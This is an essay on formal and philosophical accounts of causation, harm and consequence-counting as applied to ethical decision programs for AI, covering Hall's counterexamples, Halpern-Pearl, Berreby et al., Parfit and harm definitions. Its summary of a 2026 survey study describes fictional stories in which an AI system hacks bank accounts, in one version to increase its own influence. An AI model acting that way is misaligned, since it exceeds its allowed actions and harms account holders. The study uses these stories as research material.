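In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls down a mountain towards a hiker. She sees it coming and ducks, and it passes over her head. Let F be 1 if the boulder falls, D be 1 if she ducks, and S be 1 if she survives:

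- F = 1
- D = F
- S = D or not F

If the boulder had not fallen, she would not have ducked. If she had not ducked, with the boulder still on its way, she would have died. Her survival depends on her ducking, which depends on the boulder, so under Lewis's definition the boulder is a cause of her survival. But she would also have survived if the boulder had not fallen, so under the plain but-for test the boulder did not cause her survival, which is the more natural verdict.

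A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between a and b and between b and c, it also holds between a and c, as "taller than" does. The boulder example shows that counterfactual dependence is not transitive, but Lewis makes causation transitive by defining it through chains of dependence. Hall argues in *Two Concepts of Causation* that we use "cause" for two relations, dependence and production, and that only production is transitive. One event produces another when it helps to bring it about. On this account, the hiker's survival depends on her ducking, but ducking doesn't produce it, because ducking only stops the boulder from killing her.

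In one of many similar cases, Jones puts potassium salts in a fire, which turns the flame purple, and the purple flame ignites something nearby. The salts seem to have caused the colour but not the second fire. Gallow (2023) points out in *How to trace a causal process* that we can trace a sequence of consequences from the missiles in Cuba to the preservation of peace, though we would normally say that peace lasted in spite of the missiles.

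Defenders of transitivity can explain away the purple flame example. According to L. A. Paul, the salts caused the flame to be purple, but the flame's touching the material caused the second fire, so the effect in the first link is not the cause in the second. This doesn't work for the boulder, because the hiker's ducking is both the effect in one link and the cause in the next. Lewis instead accepts that the boulder caused her survival. He thinks we resist this because falling boulders generally kill people, and we confuse that general fact with what happened on this occasion.

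Hitchcock (2001) gives a good reply in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*. Lewis needs chains to explain why a trainee assassin's shot causes a death when a supervisor stands ready to shoot. To find the chain, we have to imagine the trainee's bullet vanishing in mid-air. The chain from the boulder to the hiker's survival is much easier to see, because the story mentions every link. If chains explained our judgements, we would have to notice obscure chains while overlooking obvious ones.

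Definitions that hold facts fixed count the trainee's shot as a cause without using chains. In the boulder case, the only fact we can hold fixed is that the hiker ducks, and if she ducks with no boulder coming, she still survives, so the boulder is not a cause of her survival. Halpern and Pearl also reject transitivity in *Causes and Explanations*, for much the same reason.

The verdict about the boulder changes, however, if we add a variable M for whether the boulder gets within a metre of the hiker's head, with M = F and S = D or not M. We can now hold M at 1 and change F to 0. The hiker has no warning, doesn't duck and dies, so the fall becomes a cause of her survival. It seems reasonable to dismiss a case where a boulder appears beside a person's head without having fallen, but the program's verdict then depends on what the modeller considers too far-fetched.

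### Switching tracks

Another of Hall's examples concerns an engineer who flips a railway switch, so that an approaching train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives exactly when and how it would have arrived otherwise. Most philosophers say that flipping the switch did not cause the arrival. Yet the equations are almost the same as those for the trainee assassin:

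| Variable | Switching | Early preemption |
|---|---|---|
| C | Engineer flips the switch: C = 1 | Trainee shoots: C = 1 |
| A | None | Supervisor is ready to shoot: A = 1 |
| D | Train takes the right-hand track: D = C | Trainee's bullet hits: D = C |
| B | Train takes the left-hand track: B = not C | Supervisor shoots: B = A and not C |
| E | Train arrives: E = D or B | Victim dies: E = D or B |

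In both models, C, D and E are 1 and B is 0. If we change the act C to 0, D becomes 0 and B becomes 1, but E stays at 1, so C fails the but-for test. If we also hold B at 0, E becomes 0, so C is a cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. C is also a cause under Lewis's chain definition, because E depends on D and D depends on C.

One way to explain the difference between the cases is to imagine removing the backup. The supervisor might not have been there, and then the victim's life would have depended on the trainee. The switching model has no similar fact to change. E is 1 whichever way the engineer sets the switch, so she chooses the train's route but not whether it arrives.

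*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) objects that the Halpern–Pearl theory makes the switch a cause of the arrival whatever its position, so leaving it alone would also have been a cause. It seems sensible to require that an act and its alternative not both cause the same outcome. But under the modified definition, the trainee's shot fails this requirement too. If he had lost his nerve and the supervisor had shot the victim, his failure to shoot would have been a cause of the death, because we could hold fixed that his bullet did not hit. Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, report that an earlier definition built on this kind of requirement correctly denies that the switch is a cause, but also denies that Suzy's throw broke the bottle.

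Lee and Bareinboim's definition lets us hold a fact fixed only if changing the act would not change that fact, though we may give it a value it did not actually have. Flipping the switch changes both tracks, so there is nothing to hold fixed, and the switch is not a cause. In the bottle case, Suzy has no effect on whether Billy throws, so we can suppose that neither throws, in which case the bottle does not break. The definition also requires that every step between cause and effect be a cause itself, and that the alternative act would not have caused the same outcome in the same way. Suzy's throw meets the definition's requirements and so counts as a cause, but Billy's does not.

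They add that the distinction between preemption and switching depends partly on how we model the cases. If we treat the supervisor's readiness as part of the background and leave out A, the equation for B becomes B = not C, and the assassin's model is identical to the engineer's. If we instead add a variable for whether the left-hand track is clear, the switching model takes the same form as the assassin's. Beckers notes that Hitchcock has used an extended model of the switch to challenge the supposed difference between the two cases. Perhaps the only difference is that we find it easier to imagine a missing supervisor than a blocked track.

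This matters to a designer who has chosen the NESS test because, as Lee and Bareinboim point out, a switch always belongs to some sufficient set and so always passes. Suppose a trolley's two tracks rejoin before they reach five workmen. A supervisor that uses the NESS rules will report that diverting the trolley was a cause of five deaths. The report is less misleading if the supervisor also runs the but-for test and adds that the five would have died anyway.

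### Four relations between events

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018), in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, work in this order. Their program first traces which events led to which others, and only then asks what would have happened without an act. (They also test whether anyone could have avoided the outcome, which bears on how to divide responsibility.) They distinguish four relations:

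| | The later event is automatic | The later event is a choice |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier event supplies a condition, and the later one happens | Causes | Enables |
| The earlier event removes a condition, and the later one does not happen | Prevents | Excludes |

Automatic events don't need an agent's decision. Choices can be actions or omissions. If John harms Sam, John causes the harm. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, John enables Pat's action and Pat causes the harm. Locking Pat in a room would exclude both the action of harming Sam and the omission of not harming Sam, since Pat would no longer have a choice to make.

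Under the but-for test, if Sam would have been safe without John's tip, the tip is a cause of the harm just as Pat's attack is. Berreby and colleagues treat the two differently because, in their program, nothing earlier in the chain determines what an agent chooses. John's tip completes the conditions for an attack, but Pat could still have decided to stay at home. They write that "we cannot be fully causally responsible for the choices of others", though they accept that we may be legally responsible for them.

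Enabling an outcome still matters morally. According to Berreby and colleagues, someone who knowingly gives an alcoholic a cocktail is to blame even if the alcoholic refuses it. If a charity fails to hand out the medical supplies that a donor paid for, the charity is more to blame, but the donor deserves no less praise.

In this scheme, a chain extends only through causing. If one event causes an automatic event, and the automatic event causes, enables, prevents or excludes something else, then the first event has that same relation to the outcome. Production at the medicine factory caused a discharge, which caused the drinking-water plant to fail, so production caused the failure. When a chain passes through a choice, Berreby and colleagues don't say how the first event relates to the final outcome. They mention an event that enables an action which then prevents something, and leave open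 whether the first event prevents it too.

In the boulder case, the fall enables the hiker to duck, and ducking prevents a collision. Because ducking is her choice, the program doesn't conclude that the fall prevented the collision. The scheme avoids the original problem here only because a person is in the middle of the chain. If the hiker were a robot that ducked automatically, the fall would cause the robot to duck, ducking would prevent the collision, and by the stated rule the boulder's fall would prevent the boulder from hitting the robot. Similarly, a driver who swerves in front of a car with automatic brakes would get credit for preventing a crash.

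Its definition of prevention does solve a related problem. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, believing that a killer has poisoned it. The killer has changed his mind, and there is no poison. The equation for survival is:

survival = antidote or no poison

The bodyguard case has the same form as the case of two factories that each cut off the water supply. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the antidote and the absence of poison together cause the survival. A program that counts parts of causes, as it must in the factory case, will then give the bodyguard some credit for saving a life, even though that life was never in danger. Berreby and colleagues count an act as prevention only if everything else the harm needed was in place. Without poison, this condition fails, so the antidote does not count as prevention.

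### Omissions

Berreby and colleagues also define when a failure to act is an event. In their system, an agent omits an action if the action was possible, no higher-priority event overrode it, and the agent did not perform it. Each omission corresponds to one action, so a bystander who could throw a drowning child a rope, call for help or swim out, but does none of these, commits three omissions.

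An omission changes nothing in the simulated world, but the program treats it as causing the opposite of what the missing action would have caused. If turning off a light would make the room dark, not turning it off causes the light to stay on. If pulling a child out of the water would end the danger, not doing so causes the danger to continue. Drowning then follows automatically, so the omission causes the death. In 2015 Berreby and colleagues wrote that we might hold the failed rescuer responsible for a death they did not cause. The 2018 system counts the omission as a cause, just as it counts leaving the trolley's switch alone as a cause of the five deaths.

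Requiring that the action be possible rules out many silly omissions, such as that of somebody in another country who doesn't throw the rope, but it doesn't rule out enough. If your flowers die because the gardener didn't water them, a neighbour with a watering can omitted to water them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to treat such cases. We could say that only abnormal behaviour can be a cause, and that the gardener's was abnormal because he was supposed to water the flowers. Or we could say that both omissions were causes, but that the neighbour's isn't worth mentioning because nobody would blame him.

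The second approach is better for an ethical supervisor because it leaves the moral question of who had a duty to water the flowers until after the causal inquiry. Its drawback is a long list of causes, particularly for a machine that could have taken thousands of actions at every moment.

### Where lawyers stop the chain

The idea that another person's choice interrupts causation comes largely from law. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré defended it in their 1959 book *Causation in the Law*. In one of their examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. As the flames die down, a second man deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns. Hart and Honoré say that the second man caused the forest fire and the first did not, but that the first would have caused it if an ordinary breeze had spread the flames.

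Hart and Honoré also thought that a coincidence could break the chain. Suppose one man knocks another to the ground, and a tree happens to fall on the victim as he lies there, killing him. Without the blow he would have been somewhere else, so the blow passes the but-for test. But the tree fell at that moment by pure chance, so they deny that the blow caused his death. The blow would count as a cause if the attacker had known that the tree was about to fall and had put him there on purpose.

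The four relations capture only part of this. A falling tree is an automatic event, and the blow supplied one of the conditions for its hitting the victim, so the program classifies the blow as causing the death. Hart and Honoré also required the second person to act freely and with knowledge of the relevant facts, which the program does not. If a murderer tells a nurse that a syringe of poison contains medicine, the nurse's injection doesn't break the chain for Hart and Honoré, because she doesn't know about the poison. In the 2018 system, her injection is an action like any other, so the murderer merely enables it.

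Lawyers disagree about the basic rule as well. Berreby and colleagues report that Moore agrees with Hart and Honoré, while John Gardner argues that an accomplice's help is a cause of the wrong. They can represent Gardner's view by adding one line to the program:

If E enables a choice, and that choice causes U, then E causes U.

This makes it easy to switch between the two theories, but the rule applies to much more than the complicity Gardner was writing about. Anyone who innocently supplied a condition for the crime would also count as a cause, such as a farmer who sold an egg to a poisoner. A program that follows Gardner needs a further condition about what the helper knew or intended.

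Courts usually ask first whether the defendant's conduct was a factual cause of the harm, normally under the but-for test. If it was, they ask whether it was also a *proximate* cause, meaning one close enough for the law to hold the defendant liable. Many courts decide this by asking what was foreseeable. In the *Wagon Mound* case of 1961, a ship leaked oil into Sydney Harbour, which later caught fire and burned a wharf. The Privy Council held that the ship's operators were not liable for the fire because they could not reasonably have foreseen that oil floating on water would burn.

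Foreseeability and voluntariness can support opposite conclusions about whether someone is responsible for a later harm. In *Stansbie v Troman*, an English case from 1948, a decorator left a client's house unlocked while he went out to buy wallpaper, and a thief stole jewellery from it. The thief acted freely, so on Hart and Honoré's account the decorator did not cause the theft. The court still held him liable because theft was the risk he should have guarded against. Hart and Honoré could accept that result by treating carelessly giving someone the opportunity to do wrong as a separate ground of liability. Unforeseeable effects centuries later are a different problem, and one for consequentialists more than for courts.

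An AI company that releases a dangerous system is in a position like the decorator's. If a user deliberately misuses the system, the user's choice comes between the release and the harm, but the misuse may have been easy to foresee. A programmer using the four relations must also decide whether the AI system's behaviour is automatic or a choice. A user who tells the system to commit a crime causes the crime if the behaviour is automatic, but only enables it if the behaviour is a choice.

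### How people judge a user, an AI system and a developer

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how laypeople judge such cases. Adults in the United Kingdom and the United States, recruited through an online survey platform, each read one story in which an AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank after an exchange with a user named Henry Brown. Participants rated how much each party caused the losses, from 0 to 100. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party's contribution, so a low rating meant the contribution seemed necessary. They answered other questions about blame and foreseeability.

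In the first study, 50 people read that Brown asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI decided by itself to hack the bank. Their mean causal rating was 80 for the AI and 42 for Brown. They put the likelihood of the losses at 16 without the AI and 38 without Brown.

The second study compared three levels of AI agency. In the low version, Brown tells the AI to get the money by hacking the bank. In the medium version, he makes the vague request from the first study. In the high version, he only mentions that he wants money for a political campaign, and the AI decides that acquiring money would increase its own influence. These were the mean ratings:

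| AI agency | People | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Likelihood without user | Likelihood without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 54 | 82 | 62 | 24 | 22 |
| Medium | 56 | 51 | 80 | 41 | 19 |
| High | 52 | 48 | 78 | 48 | 29 |

(Carro and Lagnado say that they recruited 159 people for this study, but the groups add up to 162.)

In the low version, participants thought the user and the AI were about equally necessary, yet they rated the user 20 points higher as a cause, so they were not simply applying the but-for test. They were not picking whoever was closest to the harm either, since the AI carried out the hack in every version. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people saw an AI with full instructions as lacking autonomy. This would fit the distinction between causing and enabling, with the AI counting as a tool in the low version and an agent in the others. But even when the AI chose to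 hack the bank, the user's average rating was about 50, so participants did not treat the AI's choice as completely breaking the causal chain. The ratings did not change significantly when the AI also had its own goal.

The third study swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. The low version was read by 78 people and the medium version by 82. When the AI told Brown to hack the bank, he received a mean causal rating of 84, compared with 62 for an AI that had carried out the same instruction from him. When the AI told him only to make money and he chose to hack the bank himself, he received 93 and the AI received 27. Carro and Lagnado again suggest that the person scored higher than the AI for the same action because of autonomy, since a human can refuse an instruction. They did not measure how much control participants thought each party had, so this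 explanation is plausible but untested.

The fourth study added the AI's developer. In the low version, which 81 people rated, the developer had found in testing that the system could suggest ways to attack banks, and released it anyway to beat competitors. The mean causal ratings were 86 for the user, 78 for the developer and 54 for the AI. In the medium version, which 78 people rated, the developer had not tested the system properly and the user went shopping while it worked. The mean ratings were 73 for the AI and 38 for the user. The developer's rating was slightly higher than the AI's, but the difference was not statistically significant. People were thus quite willing to treat a developer as a cause of harm that occurred through a user's request and an AI's decision.

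Carro and Lagnado conclude that mentioning the developer reduces the responsibility people assign to the user. The causal ratings support this only in the medium version, where the user's mean rating was 51 without a developer and 38 with one. In the low version, the user's mean rating was 82 without a developer and 86 with one.

Participants in this study also gave counterfactual ratings. Averaged over both versions, they put the likelihood of the losses at 21 without the AI, 28 without the developer and 58 without the user, with no significant difference between the versions. Strangely, then, people who read the low version gave the user the highest causal rating of all, while thinking that the losses would probably have happened without him. Perhaps they reasoned that if a system like this was available, somebody else would have misused it. If so, they treated other potential criminals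 as a backup and still rated the user as a cause, much as people do with Suzy.

In the last study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. There were 80 people in each group. In the medium version, the mean causal ratings were 78 for the tool, 69 for the language model and 25 for the user. The user had received 51 when the story described the AI as a single system. His rating was lower with the two-part AI even though he did the same thing in both stories and participants thought the losses somewhat less likely without him (31, compared with 41). A company could presumably make its customers look less responsible by explaining how its product works.

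These results are useful for predicting how jurors or the public might react to an AI incident, since lawyers often appeal to common sense when deciding where a chain of causes ends. But participants judged variations on a single fictional crime, alone and with the facts given to them, whereas jurors would hear conflicting evidence and argue about it. The ratings also can't establish whether a user caused a hack or merely enabled it. When participants in the first study explained their answers, 26% of the explanations mentioned intention or foreseeability, 20% autonomy and 18% broken norms. Someone who tuned a causal definition to match the ratings would build these factors into it, then count them again when assigning blame.

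## Counting consequences in a consequentialist judgement

A consequentialist program can judge an act in two ways. It can predict the whole outcome of each available act and choose the act with the best outcome, or it can list what each act caused, value each item and add up the values. The two procedures often agree, but they can disagree when a harm has a backup cause or a second sufficient cause.

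### Whole outcomes and lists of consequences

The utilitarian principle in HERA, a software library for robots that make moral decisions, compares whole outcomes. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, describe an overloaded boat that will sink and drown all four people aboard unless the crew throws the biggest one into the sea. They score each death as −1 and each survival as +1. Throwing the person overboard scores 3 − 1 = 2 and doing nothing scores −4, so the principle permits only the throw. Because the biggest person dies in both outcomes, that death can't affect the choice, and the program doesn't need to determine what caused it. HERA can run the but-for test, though its utilitarian principle doesn't use it.

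Under the counterfactual definition, the agent is not to blame for a hitman's shot, because the victim dies whatever the agent chooses. The agent would be to blame if we instead compared the end of the story with its start.

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, add up consequences instead. Their program traces the events an act led to and gives each one a weight, which depends on how many people it affects, how much those people count, and how important the value or right at stake is. These are the consequentialist principles in the two systems:

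| Principle | An act is permissible if | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism (HERA) | No alternative has a better total outcome | Whole outcomes |
| Pareto principle (HERA) | No alternative is better in some respect and worse in none | Whole outcomes |
| Act utilitarianism (2017 program) | No alternative has consequences with a greater total weight | List |
| Least bad consequence | No alternative has a less bad worst consequence | List |
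| Benefits against costs | The total weight of its consequences is not negative | List |
| No purely detrimental acts | It has a good consequence, or no bad ones | List |
| Rule utilitarianism | The consequences of all acts under the same rule have a total weight that is not negative | List |

Sarmiento and colleagues consider it obvious that consequentialism needs an account of causation. This is true of principles that use lists of an act's good and bad consequences, but comparing whole outcomes requires only predictions. Benefits against costs, for example, judges an act without looking at the alternatives, so the program must identify which good and bad things are consequences of the act. If it counted everything that was true afterwards, making a cup of tea during a famine would be impermissible, because the harms of the famine would count against it.

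The table's two versions of act utilitarianism rank acts the same way if the program uses the but-for test to list consequences. Suppose the program compares every act with doing nothing and lists only the differences. An act's total is then the value of its outcome minus the value of doing nothing. Since the value of doing nothing is the same in every comparison, subtracting it doesn't change the ranking. The two rankings can differ if the program also lists outcomes that would have happened anyway, as it will under the replacements for the but-for test.

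Berreby and colleagues test their program on a doctor who must choose between three experimental treatments for a disease that is hard to live with. The figures are for 100 patients, and the last two columns show each treatment's total weight under two accounts of what is good:

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Weight by helpfulness | Weight by right to life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 | 60 |
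| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Act utilitarianism selects Gamma if helpfulness is what matters, because a cure then counts for the treatment and a death counts against it. It selects Alpha if the right to life is what matters, because every patient who survives then counts in the treatment's favour. In that second case, the benefits-against-costs principle permits all three treatments.

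Most of Alpha's 60 points come from patients it did not affect. If everyone would have survived without treatment, the but-for test would remove the survivors and leave only the deaths, with weights of −20, −25 and −30. Act utilitarianism would still choose Alpha, but weighing benefits against costs would forbid all three treatments. So a principle that judges acts one at a time is more sensitive to the definition of causation than a principle that ranks them.

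A list of consequences can also be too short. If the crew throws the biggest person overboard, the program can trace that person's death but not the sinking, which never happens. Unless the program also lists prevented harms, its list contains one bad consequence and no good ones, and the rule against purely detrimental acts forbids the throw.

### Two polluters

Suppose two factories each gain 10 by polluting a lake, and a village suffers a harm of 100 if either does. Pollution from both is no worse for the village than pollution from one. The total value of each combination is:

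| | B pollutes | B stays clean |
|---|---|---|
| **A pollutes** | 10 + 10 − 100 = −80 | 10 − 100 = −90 |
| **A stays clean** | 10 − 100 = −90 | 0 |

If B pollutes, the best A can do is pollute too, because −80 is better than −90. The village suffers either way, and A gains 10 by polluting. The same is true of B if A pollutes. Both can therefore choose the best act given what the other does and end up with −80, when they could have had 0.

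Adding up consequences seems to do better because it favours staying clean, but it counts the village's loss twice. Under the NESS test, each factory caused the harm, so each act of polluting scores 10 − 100 = −90, and staying clean scores 0. The two scores for polluting add up to −180, although the real total is −80, because each includes the same loss of 100. Staying clean is also bad advice for A if B is certain to pollute, since A would give up its 10 and the villagers would be no better off.

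*Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (Herlau, 2022) uses a similar penalty to train an agent. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In the paper's example, a camper receives 10 for using a safe site or 20 for using an unsafe one that is easier to reach. A forest fire subtracts 100. Camping at the unsafe site starts a fire, but a pyromaniac will burn down the forest even if the camper uses the safe site. The safe site therefore scores −90 and the unsafe one −80, so an ordinary program learns to camp unsafely. Herlau instead penalizes the agent for the fire only if the agent was an actual cause of it. The safe site then scores 10 and the unsafe one still scores −80, so the agent learns to camp safely.

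That is how we would want a camper to behave, but the new scores overstate the effect of the choice, since the forest burns whichever site the agent chooses. Suppose the unsafe site were also the only place where the agent could treat an injured hiker, and treating the hiker were worth 50. Camping there would score 20 + 50 − 100 = −30, so the agent would still choose the safe site, leaving the hiker untreated even though the forest would burn anyway.

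In practice, A may not know what B will do. Let p be the probability that B pollutes. The expected value of an act is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities:

- Polluting: −80p − 90(1 − p) = 10p − 90
- Staying clean: −90p

Polluting has the higher expected value only if p is greater than 0.9. So if A compares whole outcomes, it should stay clean unless it is more than 90% sure that B will pollute. This condition is much stricter than it appears from the table, though with hundreds of factories around the lake, each could easily be that sure about the others.

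### Parfit on what people do together

We could try to avoid double counting by dividing the harm, so that each polluter is responsible for 50. Parfit (1984) argues against dividing benefits this way in *Reasons and Persons*. In his example, floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and four people can save them by standing on a platform that works a lift. Five people are available, including you, and you could instead save ten other people by yourself. If all five stay, your share of the benefit is twenty lives, which is more than ten, so on this view it seems you should stay. But the other four can save all the miners without you, so if you stay, the ten people die and no more miners are saved.

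In a second version, there are only four rescuers, and you could save fifty people elsewhere. If you leave, all hundred miners die. But your share of the hundred is now twenty-five, so it seems you should leave if you count only your share.

Parfit instead proposes choosing the act whose consequence is that people benefit most, regardless of who else contributes. This amounts to applying the but-for test to benefits and harms. If someone else is certain to save J's life, and only you can save K's arm, then on this view you should save the arm. Saving J would not benefit him in Parfit's sense, because he would have lived anyway.

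Parfit's rule runs into trouble when two people, X and Y, shoot a victim at the same moment and either shot would have killed him. Neither shot makes the victim worse off, given the other, so by the rule neither person harms him. Parfit thinks it absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. He therefore adds that an act that harms no one may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. On this view, each factory acts wrongly by polluting, because the pair achieved −80 when it could have achieved 0, but the harm is counted only once, for the pair.

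The set of acts needs some restriction, because X's shot, Y's shot and a passer-by's sneeze also form a set that together harms the victim, even though the passer-by has done nothing wrong. Limiting the set to the smallest group that could have prevented the harm excludes the sneeze, much as Halpern's minimality condition does.

A more serious objection is that if B will pollute whatever A does, A helps nobody by staying clean. *Overdetermination and Obligation* rejects the appeal to sets for another reason, arguing that the intentions of the people involved distinguish right from wrong in such cases. This gives a natural verdict on the two shooters but departs from consequentialism, and it helps less with the factories, whose owners may simply want to make medicine and speakers.

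Parfit later gave up the appeal to sets himself. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, distinguishes what is objectively right, which is what you ought to do if you knew all the relevant facts, from what is subjectively right, which is what you ought to do given what you have reason to believe. In the objective sense, he now says, X and Y together act wrongly but neither does so individually. Whether each deserves blame depends on what he had reason to believe:

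- If neither knew about the other, each had reason to think he was shortening the victim's life, so each acted wrongly in the subjective sense.
- If they agreed beforehand that both would shoot, each made the other's shot more likely by agreeing, which was wrong.
- If they made no agreement but each was certain that the other would shoot, neither expected to make the victim worse off. Parfit then looks at their motives, such as a wish to shield each other from responsibility.

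The polluters' table has the same form as what Parfit calls Regan's Case, after the philosopher Donald Regan. The best result requires both people to choose the better option, and if only one does, the result is worse than if neither had. Regan thought consequentialism was flawed because everyone could follow it and still miss the best result. Parfit replies that only individuals make decisions, and each must treat the other's act as part of the circumstances. If both factories know the figures and know that both are consequentialists, each should expect the other to aim for the obvious best result, so both should stay clean.

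If polluting brought no gain, staying clean could never make things worse, and Parfit says that the slightest chance of enough others staying clean would be reason to do so. The more profit polluting brings, the less certain an agent needs to be that too few others will stay clean for polluting to be the better choice.

His later view seems better for an agent that must choose alone. It is less suitable for the designer of a program that will run both factories. The designer is choosing for both at once, and so should compare −80 with 0, the comparison that the appeal to sets was meant to capture.

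### Harming someone who would have suffered anyway

In the 1988 draft, Parfit suggests that for moral purposes we should stop saying that someone harms a person unless the act leaves that person worse off. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, want a definition that fits the ordinary use of the word. In one of their examples, a military drone must decide whether to bomb a camp. Refugees live in one camp, and in another nearby, a rebel group is about to attack the refugees and kill them all. The drone can't tell which camp it has found. It considers only the refugees' interests and drops the bomb, and the camp turns out to be the refugees'.

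Given its aim, the drone chose correctly. Bombing would save the refugees if the camp belonged to the rebels, while holding fire would certainly leave them to die. However small the chance of hitting the right camp, bombing had the higher expected value. As it turned out, the refugees would have died either way, so they were no worse off overall, yet the drone seems to have harmed them.

Their definition appears in full in an expanded version, *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2024). Let u be the utility of an outcome for the person, from 0 to 1, and let d be a default utility, meaning roughly the level that the person could reasonably expect. An act x that led to outcome o harmed the person if:

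1. u(o) < d;
2. for some alternative act x′ and some outcome o′, doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

"Caused" here has the modified Halpern–Pearl sense. The rebels did not kill the refugees, because the bomb had already done so. If we hold fixed that the rebels did not kill them and suppose that the drone had not fired, the refugees would have lived, so the drone caused their deaths. If d is the utility of being alive, the drone also harmed them.

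Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the more usual view that an act harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. They measure harm against a default act, ā. The harm done by act a with outcome y is:

h(a, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) × max{0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)}

The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default act might have led to. P is the probability that it would have led to y*, given what actually happened, and U is the person's utility. The max means that only outcomes better than the actual one count. Swapping the two utilities gives a formula for benefit.

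If holding fire is the default act, the drone's harm is zero, because the refugees would have died anyway. The definitions also disagree about several other cases:

| Case | Causal definition | Counterfactual formula |
|---|---|---|
| Drone kills refugees whom rebels would have killed | Harm | No harm |
| Batman decides not to give Robin his golf clubs | No harm | No harm |
| The same, and a thief robs Robin, whom a golf club would have protected | Harm | No harm |
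| Doctor prescribes the standard drug, and the patient has a rare and severe reaction | Harm | No harm |
| Self-driving car hits a fence, injuring its driver, to avoid a worse crash | Harm | No harm |

These verdicts depend on the defaults. In the golf-club cases, the default utility is Robin's having no clubs and not being robbed, and the default act is keeping the clubs. A different default would change the verdict. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in much of Europe.

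In the doctor's case, prescribing the standard drug is the natural default act, so the formula compares the act with itself and gives a harm of zero. Richens and colleagues allow the questioner to choose another default, such as giving no drug. Beckers and colleagues object that this leaves it unclear which defaults are legitimate. But they offer no general rule for choosing their own default utility either, and they regard disagreement about it as part of ordinary disagreement about harm.

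Richens and colleagues also offer a more complicated definition that counts only certain causal paths, which can give the usual verdict in cases of preemption. Beckers and colleagues complain that this leaves the modeller with yet another choice and no guidance on how to make it.

The car's driver, Bob, would have been injured more seriously if the car had not swerved into the fence. Beckers and colleagues therefore add *strict harm*, which also requires that the alternative act would not have led to something worse. If the car could only swerve or carry on, it harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob says the car could have alerted him and he would have steered to safety. If that is true and the model includes the option, the car strictly harmed him.

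Beckers and colleagues insist that harm in their sense is morally neutral, since a forest fire can harm people too. By their definition, then, the drone can have harmed the refugees without having chosen wrongly. A program should not simply subtract every such harm from an act's score, because it would again count the village's loss twice when two polluters each harm the village.

### Giving harm extra weight

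The counterfactual formula is easier to combine with a comparison of whole outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that:

expected benefit − expected harm = expected utility of the act − expected utility of the default act

An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for slightly more extra benefit. Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have recovered by themselves:

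| | Recovery rate | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

To capture doctors' preference for treatment 1, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty for harm:

V = U − λh

The number λ sets how much extra weight harm gets. If λ is 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. A strict consequentialist may ask why it matters whether the disease or the doctor kills a patient, if the number of deaths is the same. A designer who thinks it does matter can use the penalty to reflect that, but the formula doesn't determine how large λ should be.

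Avoiding harm isn't the same as avoiding risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80, and her return will be $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment up to twentyfold, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. Cancelling removes the risk, but if returns are normally distributed, about 58% of the time it leaves her with less than she would otherwise have had. The trade leaves her exposed to the market but never makes her worse off than if the assistant had done nothing.

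Since harm depends on what would otherwise have happened to the same patient, we can't determine it from recovery rates. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, apply this to how much harm an AI believes its decisions will do. They assume that the AI acts on an internal causal model that correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the setting where we observe the AI. They find that we can use its behaviour to narrow the range of harm it expects, but generally not to determine the exact amount.

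If 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients recover, the expected harm of treatment could be anything from 0 to 0.2. It is 0 if everyone the treatment fails to save would have died anyway, and 0.2 if they would all have recovered without it. Two AI systems could therefore prescribe the same treatment to the same patients, with the same success, even though one system's model implies that the treatment harms no one and the other's implies that it harms some of them. Testing a system's decisions can't show that it avoids harm in this sense, so the developer also needs to know something about the model behind them.

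### Effects that nobody can foresee

An agent rarely knows the outcome of an act with certainty. In an example that Parfit adapts from Regan, ten miners are all in one of two shafts, each equally likely, and the water is rising. You have time to close one floodgate:

| | Men in shaft A | Men in shaft B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close gate 1 | 10 saved | 0 saved | 5 |
| Close gate 2 | 0 saved | 10 saved | 5 |
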